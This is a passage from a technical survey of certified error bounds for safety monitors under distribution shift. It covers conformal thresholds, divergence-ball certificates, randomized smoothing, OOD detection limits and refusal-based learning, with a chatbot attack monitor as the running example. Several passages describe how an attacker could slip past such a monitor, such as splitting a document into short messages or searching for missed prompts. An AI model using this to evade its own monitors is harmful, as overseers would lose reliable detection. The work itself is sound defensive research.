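The method also depends on the weights being right. Aolaritei and colleagues note that density ratios can be difficult to estimate accurately. Under a covariate shift, the builders could estimate them from unlabelled traffic, but few of those prompts are attacks, so the estimates would be least reliable for attacks, where they matter most. If long documents actually rose to 30% of attacks, the monitor with the threshold above would miss 7.1% of attacks.

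An f-divergence ball allows for such errors at the cost of a lower threshold. Cauchois and colleagues developed this version, and Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, set out the calculation. It needs only two outcomes, caught and missed. If the miss rate under P is e, the worst-case miss rate over a ball of radius r is the largest m for which

$$e\,f\!\left(\frac{m}{e}\right)+(1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-m}{1-e}\right)\le r .$$

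The smallest shift that lets the adversary reach a miss rate of m makes all missed attacks more common by one factor and all caught attacks less common by another. For the total variation distance, m is e + r, the same as in the Lévy–Prokhorov formula with δ = 0. For the chi-squared divergence, the condition is (m − e)²/(2e(1 − e)) ≤ r. The rise in long documents has a chi-squared divergence of 0.0139. To keep the worst-case miss rate at 5% under that shift, e must be at most 2.43%, which puts the threshold at the 24th lowest score.

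| What the builders assume about the shift | Threshold for a 5% target |
|---|---|
| No shift | 50th lowest |
| Long documents rise to exactly 15% | 41st |
| No attack becomes more than 1.5 times as common | 33rd |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 0.0139 | 24th |
| Total variation ball, ρ = 5% | alarm on everything |

The chi-squared and density-ratio sets leave a usable threshold because an adversary can't make rare misses common without greatly increasing their density. Neither set covers new kinds of attack, so a team that expects such attacks still needs a margin for ρ.

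Ai and Ren (2024) combine the two approaches. They reweight the calibration data for the part of the shift that is identifiable from the inputs, and use an f-divergence ball to protect against changes in the relation between input and outcome. Builders can then use a narrow assumption for what they can measure and keep the wider margin for the rest. The guarantee can be approximate.

### Tests on images and a simulated vehicle

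Aolaritei and colleagues tested their margin on image classifiers that return a set of possible labels. A label's score is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives it, and the set contains every label whose score is below the threshold. A larger margin makes the sets larger and less informative, just as it causes more false alarms in a monitor.

The experiments used handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, with a target coverage of 90%. The shift added random noise of up to u to every pixel value and replaced a share p of the correct labels with neighbouring ones. It had three levels, from u = 0.25 and p = 1% to u = 1 and p = 5%. Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew. The Lévy–Prokhorov version and a version based on a chi-squared ball both reached the target at every level. Their prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but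 on the digits the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller.

The choice of margin makes these results less conclusive. Setting ρ = p follows directly from the theory, but δ should be u times the Lipschitz constant of the score. Aolaritei and colleagues found that estimates of this constant gave a loose bound, so they set δ = 2u, which worked in their tests. The coverage they measured is therefore evidence that the margin was large enough on these images, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that coverage. For the chi-squared method, they tuned the radius separately for each level of noise.

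A harder test used wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with 182 possible labels. The shifted test images came from different camera positions, which changed the lighting, the background and the mix of animals. Aolaritei and colleagues tried many combinations of δ between 0 and 2 and ρ between 0% and 2%. The best combinations reached 90% coverage with about 7 labels per set. Finding them requires knowing the coverage on the shifted images, so the experiment shows that a suitable margin exists but not how a team could have chosen it beforehand.

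Rahaman and colleagues tried to choose the margin from conditions that a vehicle can observe. In their simulator, a vehicle drives along a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. It predicts their paths and keeps out of a region around each prediction. Each run's score is the largest scaled prediction error over all times, forecasts and agents, so one threshold covers the entire run. The researchers aimed for the regions to contain the true paths in 90% of runs.

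The vehicle measures how fast the others move sideways, and a generative model produces synthetic calibration scores for that speed. These scores match current conditions better than a fixed calibration set, so a smaller margin is enough. Rahaman and colleagues added a δ for the remaining difference but no ρ. Across ten environments with progressively larger shifts, the versions with a margin met the 90% target and had almost no collisions. With a fixed calibration set and no margin, a vehicle that planned its whole route at the start often violated the safety constraint. Synthetic data without a margin also led to some violations.

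Vehicles that replanned at every step had fewer collisions even when their prediction regions failed, so a good safety record doesn't prove that the coverage guarantee holds. The method also needs a value for δ. One version estimated it from data collected in the test environment, and for conditions without data the paper proposes using the most similar known conditions. Rahaman and colleagues prefer this approach to adjusting the threshold during use, which controls errors only on average over time.

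### Thresholds moved to other medical documents

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when builders apply an existing threshold to new data without any margin for shift. CARE checks medical summaries written by a language model. One of its monitors flags statements that the source doesn't support, and the other flags important sentences in the source that the summary omitted.

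The omission monitor has two thresholds, because it flags a sentence only if the sentence seems both important and missing from the summary. Bedi and colleagues list pairs of thresholds in advance, starting with those that flag the most. They test in turn whether each pair leaves at most 15% of a document's omissions unflagged on average, and stop at the first pair that fails. With 95% confidence, all the pairs that passed meet the target, so the researchers can use the one that flags the least.

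If a monitor has more than one condition for an alarm, the calibration has to include all of them jointly, because each added condition can suppress correct alarms. When the researchers calibrated only the importance threshold and then added the other condition, 18.8% to 49.8% of omissions went unflagged, depending on the dataset.

The five datasets were conversations between doctors and patients, hospital notes, radiology reports, discharge records and biomedical articles. Applying the thresholds from each dataset to the other four gave 20 tests, none of which was covered by a guarantee. In 19 of them, the share of unflagged omissions was at most 11.6%, within the 15% target. In the other, which applied the thresholds from discharge records to hospital notes, it was 15.5%.

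Slack in the thresholds explains much of this success. On their own datasets, the thresholds left only 2.1% to 10.3% of omissions unflagged, partly because of the 95% confidence requirement. The discharge thresholds left 9.1% unflagged on their own data, so they could absorb any shift with a total variation distance of up to 5.9%. That rate rose to 15.5% on hospital notes, so the distance for this shift was at least 6.4%. The other shifts may have been just as large but in directions that did little harm. A team that relies on such slack should calculate how much it has and use that as its ρ.

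The monitor for unsupported statements had a smaller margin. Its target was to have at most 15% of summaries contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. With thresholds calibrated on short discharge records, the rate on long ones was 17.5%, compared with 12.7% with randomly selected calibration documents. Long documents give more chances for an error, and a single missed sentence counts as a failure. Calibrating on long records and testing on short ones gave a rate of 8.5%.

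A valid threshold can also flag most of the text. For the three types of long document, the omission monitor had to flag 62% to 72% of source sentences to meet its target. When Bedi and colleagues used a small language model to score the summaries on two of the datasets, the calibrated threshold flagged every sentence. The miss rate was within the target, but the monitor no longer helped anyone find the errors.

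### Errors in the calibration data

A wrong calibration score, however extreme, can move the threshold by only one place in the ranking, much as an outlier has limited influence on Huber's estimator. If up to 10 of the 1,000 calibration attacks could be wrong in any way, the builders can protect the bound by lowering the rank by 10, from 50th to 40th. When ρ = 2%, the same correction lowers the rank from 30th to 20th. Allowing for corruption in 1% of the calibration data lowers the rank by as much as adding one percentage point to ρ, and a cautious builder has to allow for both corruption and shift.

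The effect of labelling errors depends on their direction. Suppose labellers overlook ten well-disguised attacks. The monitor probably scores these low too, so the calibration set loses its hardest cases and the threshold ends up too high. If labellers instead mistake ten harmless prompts for attacks, the extra low scores usually pull the threshold down, which increases false alarms but doesn't endanger the bound on misses.

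Bedi and colleagues tested this by adding errors to the labels of unsupported statements. On the doctor-patient conversations, the rate of failed summaries stayed at or below 15% even when the labels omitted up to 20% of the unsupported statements. When the label errors coincided with the monitor's mistakes, the rate rose to 16–17% on two datasets and to 27% on the discharge records. Such overlap is plausible for CARE because its labels come from GPT-5 and its scores come from the smaller GPT-5-mini.

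A guarantee also covers only what the labels count as errors. On a small sample of the conversations, the omission monitor failed to flag 6.7% of omissions under one clinician's labels and 21.0% under another's, because the two clinicians disagreed about which omissions were important.

### When the average hides a subgroup

A conformal bound limits the average miss rate over all attacks, so the chatbot monitor's guarantee is correct even though its miss rate on long documents is much higher than average. The margin for shift doesn't limit the miss rate on long documents either, because it limits only the average miss rate under each distribution in the ball.

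Bedi and colleagues state the same limitation for CARE, whose guarantees don't apply separately to each document or patient group. An average can also hide how many documents are affected. The omission monitor flags most omissions but leaves at least one unflagged in 56% to 94% of long documents.

If the groups are known, the builders can calibrate each one separately. With 100 long documents, the threshold for a 5% target is the 5th lowest of their scores, which gives a bound of 5/101, or 4.95%. With 900 short messages, the threshold is the 45th lowest score, which gives a bound of 4.99%. The threshold for long documents is lower than before and the one for short messages is higher, so short messages cause fewer false alarms. Since both bounds are below 5%, the 5% limit holds for every mixture of the two lengths, and the builders no longer need a margin for changes in the mix.

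The number of calibration attacks limits how finely they can be divided into groups. A group needs at least 19 attacks before any of their scores can serve as a threshold that meets a 5% target on average, and at least 59 to meet it with 95% confidence. The monitor must also be able to tell which group a prompt belongs to. An attacker who splits a long document into several short messages gets the threshold for short messages, even though the calibration set may contain no short messages of that kind.

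## Bounding the error of a finished monitor

Sometimes an operator has to rely on a monitor that nobody can change, such as a supplier's black box with a fixed threshold. The operator can still ask for a certificate, which is a computed upper bound on that monitor's error over a shift set. The bounds e + ρ and B·e are simple certificates that need only the miss rate e on held-out attacks. Other certificates cover different shift sets, and some use unlabelled data from the new distribution instead of a radius.

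### A bound from the mean and variance of the loss

Weber and colleagues derived a certificate for Hellinger balls that works for any model, provided the loss has an upper limit. If a monitor's error rate is e under P, its error rate under any distribution within a Hellinger distance h of P is at most

$$e+2h(1-h^2)\sqrt{2-h^2}\,\sqrt{e(1-e)}+h^2(2-h^2)(1-2e).$$

For the chatbot monitor, with P as the distribution of attacks and e = 5%, the bound is 12.9% at h = 0.1 and 36.9% at h = 0.3.

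The proof converts distances between distributions into angles. A density integrates to 1, so its square root is a vector of length 1. If the distance between P and Q is h, the angle θ between their vectors satisfies cos θ = 1 − h². The miss rate is the squared length of the vector's component on missed attacks. If the miss rate under P is 5%, the vector for P tilts 12.9° towards the missed attacks, since sin²(12.9°) is 5%. The vector for Q can tilt at most θ further. At h = 0.3, θ is 24.5°, so the miss rate under Q is at most sin²(37.4°), or 36.9%.

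Weber and colleagues prove a more general result with a Gram matrix, the table of all inner products among a set of arrows. Its determinant can't be negative, which limits how much the average loss can change between P and Q. For a loss between 0 and M with mean μ and variance v under P, the bound is

$$\mu+2h(1-h^2)\sqrt{2-h^2}\,\sqrt{v}+h^2(2-h^2)\left(M-\mu-\frac{v}{M-\mu}\right).$$

For a given mean, the upper bound is smaller when the loss varies less. Suppose the operator rates the damage from each attack between 0 and 1, and the ratings have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The average damage is then at most 0.097 at h = 0.1. A miss rate of 0.05 has a higher bound, 0.129, because its loss is always 0 or 1 and so has a standard deviation of 0.22.

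The builders know the mean and variance only from a sample, so Weber and colleagues add a margin for each. Their published formula appears to contain a misprint, because at h = 0 it reduces to the observed average loss with no margin. For error rates, the builders can avoid the problem by replacing e with its upper confidence limit, since the variance, e(1−e), depends only on e. The chatbot monitor's limit is 6.3%, so its certificate becomes 14.8% at h = 0.1 and 39.7% at h = 0.3, with 95% confidence.

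The bound reaches 100% when h² = 1 − √e, which is h = 0.88 for this monitor, but it already allows half of all attacks to get through at h = 0.39. A monitor with no errors under P still has a bound of h²(2−h²), or 2% at h = 0.1, because a Hellinger ball of that radius includes shifts in which 2% of attacks are entirely new, and the monitor could miss them all. If new attacks are the only concern, a contamination model gives a smaller bound. Replacing 5% of the attacks with new ones requires h = 0.16. The Hellinger certificate at that radius is 19%, compared with 9.75% under contamination, because the ball also includes shifts in which attackers use more of the old attacks that get through.

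### Tests on ImageNet and coloured digits

The certificate takes almost no computation, even for a very large network, because it needs only the losses on held-out data. Weber and colleagues applied it to language models on text datasets and to EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They plotted the bounds as curves over h, at 99% confidence, and describe the ImageNet bounds as the first non-vacuous ones at that scale. An error bound of 90% would also be non-vacuous, so how useful a curve is depends on which h the builders can justify.

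They also generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for a collection of images and a collection of reviews. The certificates held, and the actual errors were clearly below the bound because random changes rarely come close to the worst case.

The bound was much tighter on a task designed to mislead the classifier. In the training images, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the classifier learned to rely on colour. The researchers then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a classifier gets every original digit right and every recoloured one wrong, its error rate is the share of recoloured digits, which is the bound the certificate gives for e = 0.

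In a synthetic experiment, Weber and colleagues shifted every input by the same vector and compared the Hellinger certificate with two certificates based on Wasserstein distances. The Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. But for light fog, the Hellinger certificate is as vacuous as the total variation bound.

### Certificates for small changes to each input

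For fog, it makes more sense to limit how far each input moves. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines this limit with a computed bound on how sensitive the loss is to such movement. If inputs move by r on average and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the average loss rises by at most Lr. The certificate holds for any proven value of L, even a loose one, but assumes that each input keeps its correct label. It suits losses that change gradually, but the miss rate itself has no finite L because a miss occurs as soon as a score drops below the threshold.

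Randomized smoothing can certify individual alarms instead. The operator adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the monitor on every noisy copy and uses the average score, s̄. If someone moves the input by a distance r, the noisy copies come from a normal distribution that overlaps with the original one. For any monitor whose scores lie between 0 and 1, the new average is therefore at least

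$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar s)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With an average score of 0.90, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the score can't fall below 0.78.

The distance over which an alarm is certain, called the certified radius, depends heavily on the threshold. In this example, it is 0.64 for a threshold of 0.5 and 0.93 for a threshold of 0.28. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024), which smooths a detector of manufacturing defects, therefore reports a certified AUC computed over many thresholds. More noise increases the radius for a given average score, but the paper identifies a major limitation, which is that too much noise hides the defects. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adds a diffusion model, which removes noise from images, to improve certified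 detection of unfamiliar images.

To bound the miss rate using certified radii, the builders count the held-out attacks that the monitor already misses and those it might miss after a movement of up to r. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 attacks score below the threshold and another 70 have a certified radius below r. If no attack moves further than r, the monitor misses at most 12% of these attacks and, with 95% confidence, at most about 14% of attacks across the whole distribution. If a share ρ of attacks may also change arbitrarily, the builders add ρ to the bound.

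Smoothing leaves the monitor's weights unchanged, but the operator has to run the monitor hundreds or thousands of times per input and allow for sampling error in the average. The operator also has to set a new threshold for the smoothed scores. The guarantee becomes vacuous when r is so large that few attacks have a certified radius of at least r. For text, the builders could add noise to a language model's activations, but they would then have to show that future attacks produce activations close to those of known attacks.

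### Unfamiliar inputs with a proven worst case

Some monitors are meant to detect inputs that belong to none of the classes a system was trained on. A simple one raises an alarm when the classifier's confidence in its best answer is low. An attacker can defeat it by slightly changing an unfamiliar image until the classifier becomes confident. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) bounds the classifier's confidence at every point in a small ball around an unfamiliar image.

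Bitterwolf and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper bounds on the value of every unit in a network, layer by layer. If two pixels have values of 0.50 and 0.30 and each may change by 0.01, a unit that adds them has a value between 0.78 and 0.82. The next layer's bounds are calculated from these intervals. The method is fast but ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If two units both add the same two pixels, their difference is always 0, yet the intervals allow anything from −0.04 to 0.04. This excess width accumulates in deep networks, so they had to train a network specifically to keep the bounds low.

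That requirement rules out a classifier that is already finished. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, moved the guarantee to a separate small network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is familiar. The combined system, called ProoD, relies on the classifier to that extent and otherwise gives all K classes equal probability. If interval propagation proves that the discriminator's output stays below u throughout the ball, the confidence can't exceed

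$$\frac1K+\left(1-\frac1K\right)u,$$

whatever the classifier does. With ten classes and u = 0.2, that is 28%. Builders can add a discriminator to an existing classifier, although the guarantees are stronger if they train the classifier together with the fixed discriminator.

The table gives results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. An attacker may change each pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range. The guaranteed AUROC is a proven lower limit, and the AUROC under attack is the lowest the researchers' own attacks achieved.

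| Detector | Classifier accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfamiliar images, no certificate | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, one version | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | none | 0.726 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues' method loses more than seven percentage points of accuracy here, although they had reported that certified detection was possible without much loss. ProoD keeps the accuracy. Its guaranteed AUROC of 0.533 is within 0.01 of its AUROC under real attacks, so a tighter bound could hardly improve it, but it is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On larger photographs of animals, with aircraft as the unfamiliar images, ProoD had an ordinary AUROC of 0.998 and a guaranteed one of 0.674. The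 discriminator alone had 0.928 and 0.893, which may suit a team that expects attacks and can accept more errors when there are none.

An operator needs error rates at a fixed threshold, but the guarantee fails there. Meinke and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, a false-alarm rate of 5%. They found that no method available at the time, including their own, could prove a useful limit on the miss rate, which is the share of perturbed unfamiliar images that the detector accepts. The certificates also don't cover kinds of unfamiliar image outside the test collections, or changes to familiar images, which could cause false alarms.

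### Using unlabelled data from the new distribution

Once a monitor has been running for some time, its operator has plenty of new inputs but few correct labels. A classical bound for this situation goes back to Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in 2006 and refined it in 2010. Let m be the monitor, and consider a class of alternative classifiers f. In a standard form, given by Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, the bound is

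$$\mathrm{err}_Q(m)\le \mathrm{err}_P(m)+\lambda+\max_f\big[\Pr_Q(m\neq f)-\Pr_P(m\neq f)\big],$$

where λ is the smallest total error that any single f has on P and Q together.

The proof compares the monitor with the classifier f that achieves λ. On Q, the monitor's error rate is at most f's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. The last term of the bound limits how much higher this disagreement rate can be on Q than on P. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on P is at most the sum of their error rates on P. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

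The operator can estimate the last term from unlabelled data, but finding the maximum can be computationally impractical even for simple classes. Estimating λ requires labels from Q, because a concept shift such as the aviation authority's new minimum distance raises the monitor's error without changing any term except λ.

The bound is loose even without a shift. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of 5% and the monitor matches it, λ is 10% and the total is 15%. Stavropoulos reduces this by replacing the first and last terms with a single quantity,

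$$\max_f\big[\Pr_Q(m\neq f)-\mathrm{err}_P(f)\big],$$

which also needs no labels from Q. This quantity is never larger than the two terms it replaces. For a monitor trained to make it as small as possible, the total without a shift is close to 10%. The improvement still leaves λ unknown.

### Training a critic to disagree with the monitor

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) found in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that older versions of the bound are usually vacuous in practice. These versions measure how well a classifier from the class can tell the old data from the new. If all new prompts are in French and all old ones in English, a simple classifier can separate them perfectly, so the bound is vacuous even if the monitor works equally well in both languages.

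Their method trains a second classifier, the critic, to give the same verdicts as the monitor on old data and different verdicts on new data. If a simple critic can do both, the old data leave room for a rule under which the monitor is often wrong on the new data. With n_P labelled old examples and n_Q unlabelled new ones that the critic's training did not use, the error on Q is at most

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_P(m)+\widehat{\Pr}_Q(m\neq c)-\widehat{\Pr}_P(m\neq c)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln 100}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}}$$

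with 99% confidence, where c is the critic and hats mark observed shares. Suppose the monitor is wrong on 5% of 10,000 old examples, and the critic differs from it on 2% of those and on 14% of 10,000 new ones. The last term is 3.4%, so the bound is 5 + 12 + 3.4 = 20.4%. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the last term alone would be 10.7%.

The formula assumes that, from old data to new, the monitor's disagreement with the true labels increases by no more than its disagreement with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They defend it by arguing that the true labels aren't chosen to make a particular classifier fail. The critics are linear classifiers that use either the model's internal features or only its final outputs.

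Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, changed the critic's training to get a tighter bound. Where old and new data overlap, the original method trains the critic to both agree and disagree with the monitor on similar inputs. The new version trains it to disagree mainly on new inputs that a separate classifier can tell apart from the old ones. It assumes that the monitor does no worse on new inputs than on old ones where the data overlap. The table gives their results on image collections. The gap is the average difference between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points.

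| Method | Bound held, ordinary training | Gap, ordinary training | Bound held, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the model's confidence | 28.6% | 6.6 | 20.0% |
| Original critic, internal features | 100% | 28.4 | 100% |
| Original critic, final outputs | 98.9% | 15.3 | 75.0% |
| Mishra and Liu's critic, internal features | 98.9% | 25.4 | 93.3% |
| Mishra and Liu's critic, final outputs | 93.4% | 11.9 | 73.3% |

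Domain-adversarial training makes a model's features look alike on old and new data. The critic then has few differences to exploit, so the bound is low whether or not the model is accurate. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this problem from their assumption. Builders who want to use the certificate should therefore not train the monitor this way.

A badly trained critic can also make the bound too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, the original training loss can fail to find the critic that disagrees most, even with unlimited data. Training with the paper's replacement loss found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. With two classes the losses are equivalent, so a monitor that only decides whether to raise an alarm doesn't have this problem.

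The evidence on how often the bound fails is mixed. Rosenfeld and Garg found no more violations than the confidence level allows. When Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiments, the bound failed too often at high confidence levels with either loss. They included domain-adversarial models, which may explain part of the difference. They also altered up to half of the new images to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. Their own critic found the largest disagreement in these tests, but they acknowledge that the assumption behind the bound may fail. An attacker who searches for prompts that the monitor misses could make that assumption fail in a similar way, so the argument about nature is a weak defence for a security monitor.

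Two other methods estimate the effect of a shift from samples. Correia and Louizos use unlabelled inputs to bound how much coverage a conformal threshold can lose, and note that the bound may be loose if nothing is known about the shift. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) estimates separate terms for changes in the inputs and changes in the labels. The label term requires some labelled examples from the new distribution.

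When attacks are rare, a bound on the error over all traffic, such as the total variation bound, barely limits the miss rate. To bound the miss rate, the operator needs labelled attacks from the new distribution, but 59 independent ones are enough to show with 95% confidence that it is at most 5%, if the monitor catches them all.

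## When the shift has no bound: what is impossible and what refusal allows

Every bound so far has needed a limit on the shift, an assumption about a critic, or labelled data from the new distribution Q. An operator who has none of these might train a second model to recognise any input unlike the training data, so that the monitor can pass such inputs to another check without anyone having to guess how the data will change. No algorithm can do this task, called out-of-distribution detection, in general from the training data alone. If the monitor may refuse inputs and its builders also have unlabelled inputs from Q, it can have a guarantee for every Q, but nobody can limit in advance how many inputs it will refuse.

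### Learning what is unfamiliar from familiar inputs

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies an algorithm that must produce a detector using only familiar inputs, drawn from P. When the detector is used, a share u of its inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution. The algorithm receives no information about u or that distribution.

Let a(g) be the share of familiar inputs that a detector g wrongly flags, and b(g) the share of unfamiliar inputs that it wrongly accepts. Its total error is (1−u)a(g) + u·b(g). Detection is learnable if, as the training sample grows, the algorithm's total error approaches the lowest total error of any detector in its class, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration. Fang and colleagues prove that this requires

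$$\min_g\big[(1-u)\,a(g)+u\,b(g)\big]=(1-u)\min_g a(g)+u\min_g b(g)$$

for every u from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

The training data do not depend on u, so the algorithm has to choose one detector g for all values of u. That detector must be close to the best both when no inputs are unfamiliar, which requires a(g) to be nearly minimal, and when almost all inputs are unfamiliar, which requires b(g) to be nearly minimal. The equation expresses the condition that a single detector meets both requirements.

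Overlapping distributions can violate the condition. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones evenly between 0.8 and 1.8. A detector that flags nothing has a(g) = 0, and one that flags everything has b(g) = 0, so the right-hand side is zero. But a fifth of each kind lies between 0.8 and 1, where no detector can tell them apart, so if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, every detector has a total error of at least 10%.

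The best decision in the overlap also depends on u. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the detector should accept everything below 1, which gives a total error of 2%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the same detector has an error of 18%, while one that flags everything above 0.8 has an error of 2%. Additional familiar data wouldn't help the algorithm choose between these detectors.

Fang and colleagues show that if the distributions can be anything, detection isn't learnable with any class that contains at least two different detectors. They prove a corresponding impossibility result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on u, covering any class in which two detectors rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Overlap is also likely for a chatbot monitor, because an attacker may deliberately write like an ordinary user.

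### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide

Learning can fail even if no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar. One of Fang and colleagues' theorems shows this for classes of detectors with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for alarms above a threshold on a line, 2 for alarms inside an interval, and 5,001 for a linear probe with 5,000 weights and an adjustable threshold. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension is enough to ensure that a classifier with low training error also does well on new data. It isn't enough for out-of-distribution detection if some detectors in the class accept infinitely many inputs and every input is flagged by at least one detector. A detector of limited complexity has to generalise from the training inputs to the gaps between them, where unfamiliar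 inputs may lie.

Learning becomes possible if the number of possible inputs is finite and the class contains every possible detector (except, perhaps, the one that flags everything). The algorithm can flag whatever it hasn't seen. With 1,000 possible inputs and 100,000 training examples, such a detector would wrongly flag at most about 0.4% of familiar inputs on average and accept no unfamiliar ones. There are far too many possible prompts for this to work on them.

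Fang and colleagues also consider the case in which only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, as when researchers work with a limited number of image collections. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, some detector performs nearly as well as possible on both that distribution and every unfamiliar one that might accompany it. The excess error then falls almost as fast as 1/√n. This result suits unfamiliar images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

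Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of success. They let the algorithm draw as many familiar examples as it needed, with no limit fixed in advance, and did not restrict the class of detectors. Learning from separate distributions is still impossible in general, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions and no single detector works for all of them. This result disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. The table shows what changes when the builders know more.

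| What the builders know, besides separation | Is detection learnable? | Can they fix a sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A minimum distance separates the two kinds | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size |
| One kind has a density that never changes abruptly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
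| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region and have a density | Yes | No |

If unfamiliar inputs are always more than 0.1 away from anything familiar, the detector can accept every input within 0.1 of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the sample grows. For inputs between 0 and 1, dividing the range into ten cells of width 0.1 shows that 370 examples are enough to keep the average share of wrongly flagged inputs below 1%. In ten dimensions, the same argument requires about 10¹⁵ cells and more examples than anyone could collect.

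Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have helpful properties like these. To rely on such a property, builders of a monitor would need reason to believe it also holds for future inputs. A minimum distance is plausible for a camera pointed at the wrong scene, but much less so for prompts, since changing a few words can turn a harmless question into an attack.

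### Refusing after a look at the new inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) changed the task by letting the classifier refuse some inputs and letting its builders choose which ones after seeing unlabelled inputs from Q.

Both changes are necessary. A classifier that must always answer can fail on inputs far from its training data, because that data does not determine their labels. If it may refuse but its refusal rule is fixed beforehand, an attacker can look for one input that it confidently misclassifies and submit that input thousands of times. The input may look ordinary, in which case the attack can be detected only from the number of copies.

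Let f be the correct rule, which gives each input its true label, and assume that f belongs to a known class C. The guarantee concerns two rates. The refusal rate on P, written ref_P, is the share of familiar inputs that the monitor refuses. The error rate on Q, written err_Q, is the share of new inputs on which the monitor gives a wrong verdict. A method achieves PQ learning if, for all distributions P and Q and every f in C,

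$$\mathrm{ref}_P+\mathrm{err}_Q\le\gamma$$

with high probability, where γ is a tolerance that the builders choose and can make as small as they like by collecting enough data. No radius appears because Q can be anything.

A refusal doesn't count as an error on Q, so a monitor that refused everything would have err_Q = 0. The limit on ref_P rules this out. err_Q is a share of all new inputs, including refused ones. If the monitor answers only 10% of them and err_Q is 5%, half of its verdicts are wrong.

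### How Rejectron chooses what to refuse

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, has four steps:

1. It trains a monitor m in the usual way, by choosing the classifier in C with the fewest errors on the labelled training data.
2. It searches C for a classifier c that agrees with m on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the new inputs that it hasn't yet refused.
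3. If they disagree on more than a share γ of the new inputs, it refuses every input on which c and m differ, including future ones, and returns to step 2.
4. Otherwise it stops, and m gives verdicts on everything that remains.

Step 2 resembles the search for a critic in the previous section, but Rejectron uses the disagreement to decide what to refuse rather than to compute an error bound. Ordinary training software can do the search on an artificial data set that contains every training input n + 1 times, labeled with m's verdict, and every remaining new input once, labeled with the opposite of m's verdict. A single disagreement with m on a training input then adds more errors than disagreeing on all the new inputs could remove. Each round refuses more than a share γ of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/γ rounds.

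The error bound holds because the correct rule f is one of the candidates. Both f and m fit the training data perfectly. If m were wrong on more than a share γ of the remaining new inputs, f would disagree with m on all the inputs m got wrong, so the search would find f or a classifier that disagrees with m even more, and the algorithm would continue. The refusal bound holds because Rejectron never refuses a training input. The refused region is simple, since m and at most 1/γ other classifiers define it, and a simple region that contains none of many draws from P is unlikely to have a high probability under P.

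### A threshold on a line

Suppose a monitor reads a single number x, and an input is harmful if x is above some unknown threshold. The builders have 1,000 labelled training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest harmless one is 0.598 and the lowest harmful one is 0.601, so training puts the threshold at 0.600. They also have 1,000 new unlabelled inputs, 700 between 0 and 1 and 300 between 1 and 2. They set γ to 5%.

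Any candidate that fits the training data must have its threshold between 0.598 and 0.601. It can disagree with the monitor only inside that gap, which contains one or two of the new inputs. Rejectron therefore stops at once and refuses nothing. The monitor raises an alarm on all 300 inputs above 1, although the training data contained nothing like them. These alarms are correct if the true rule is a threshold.

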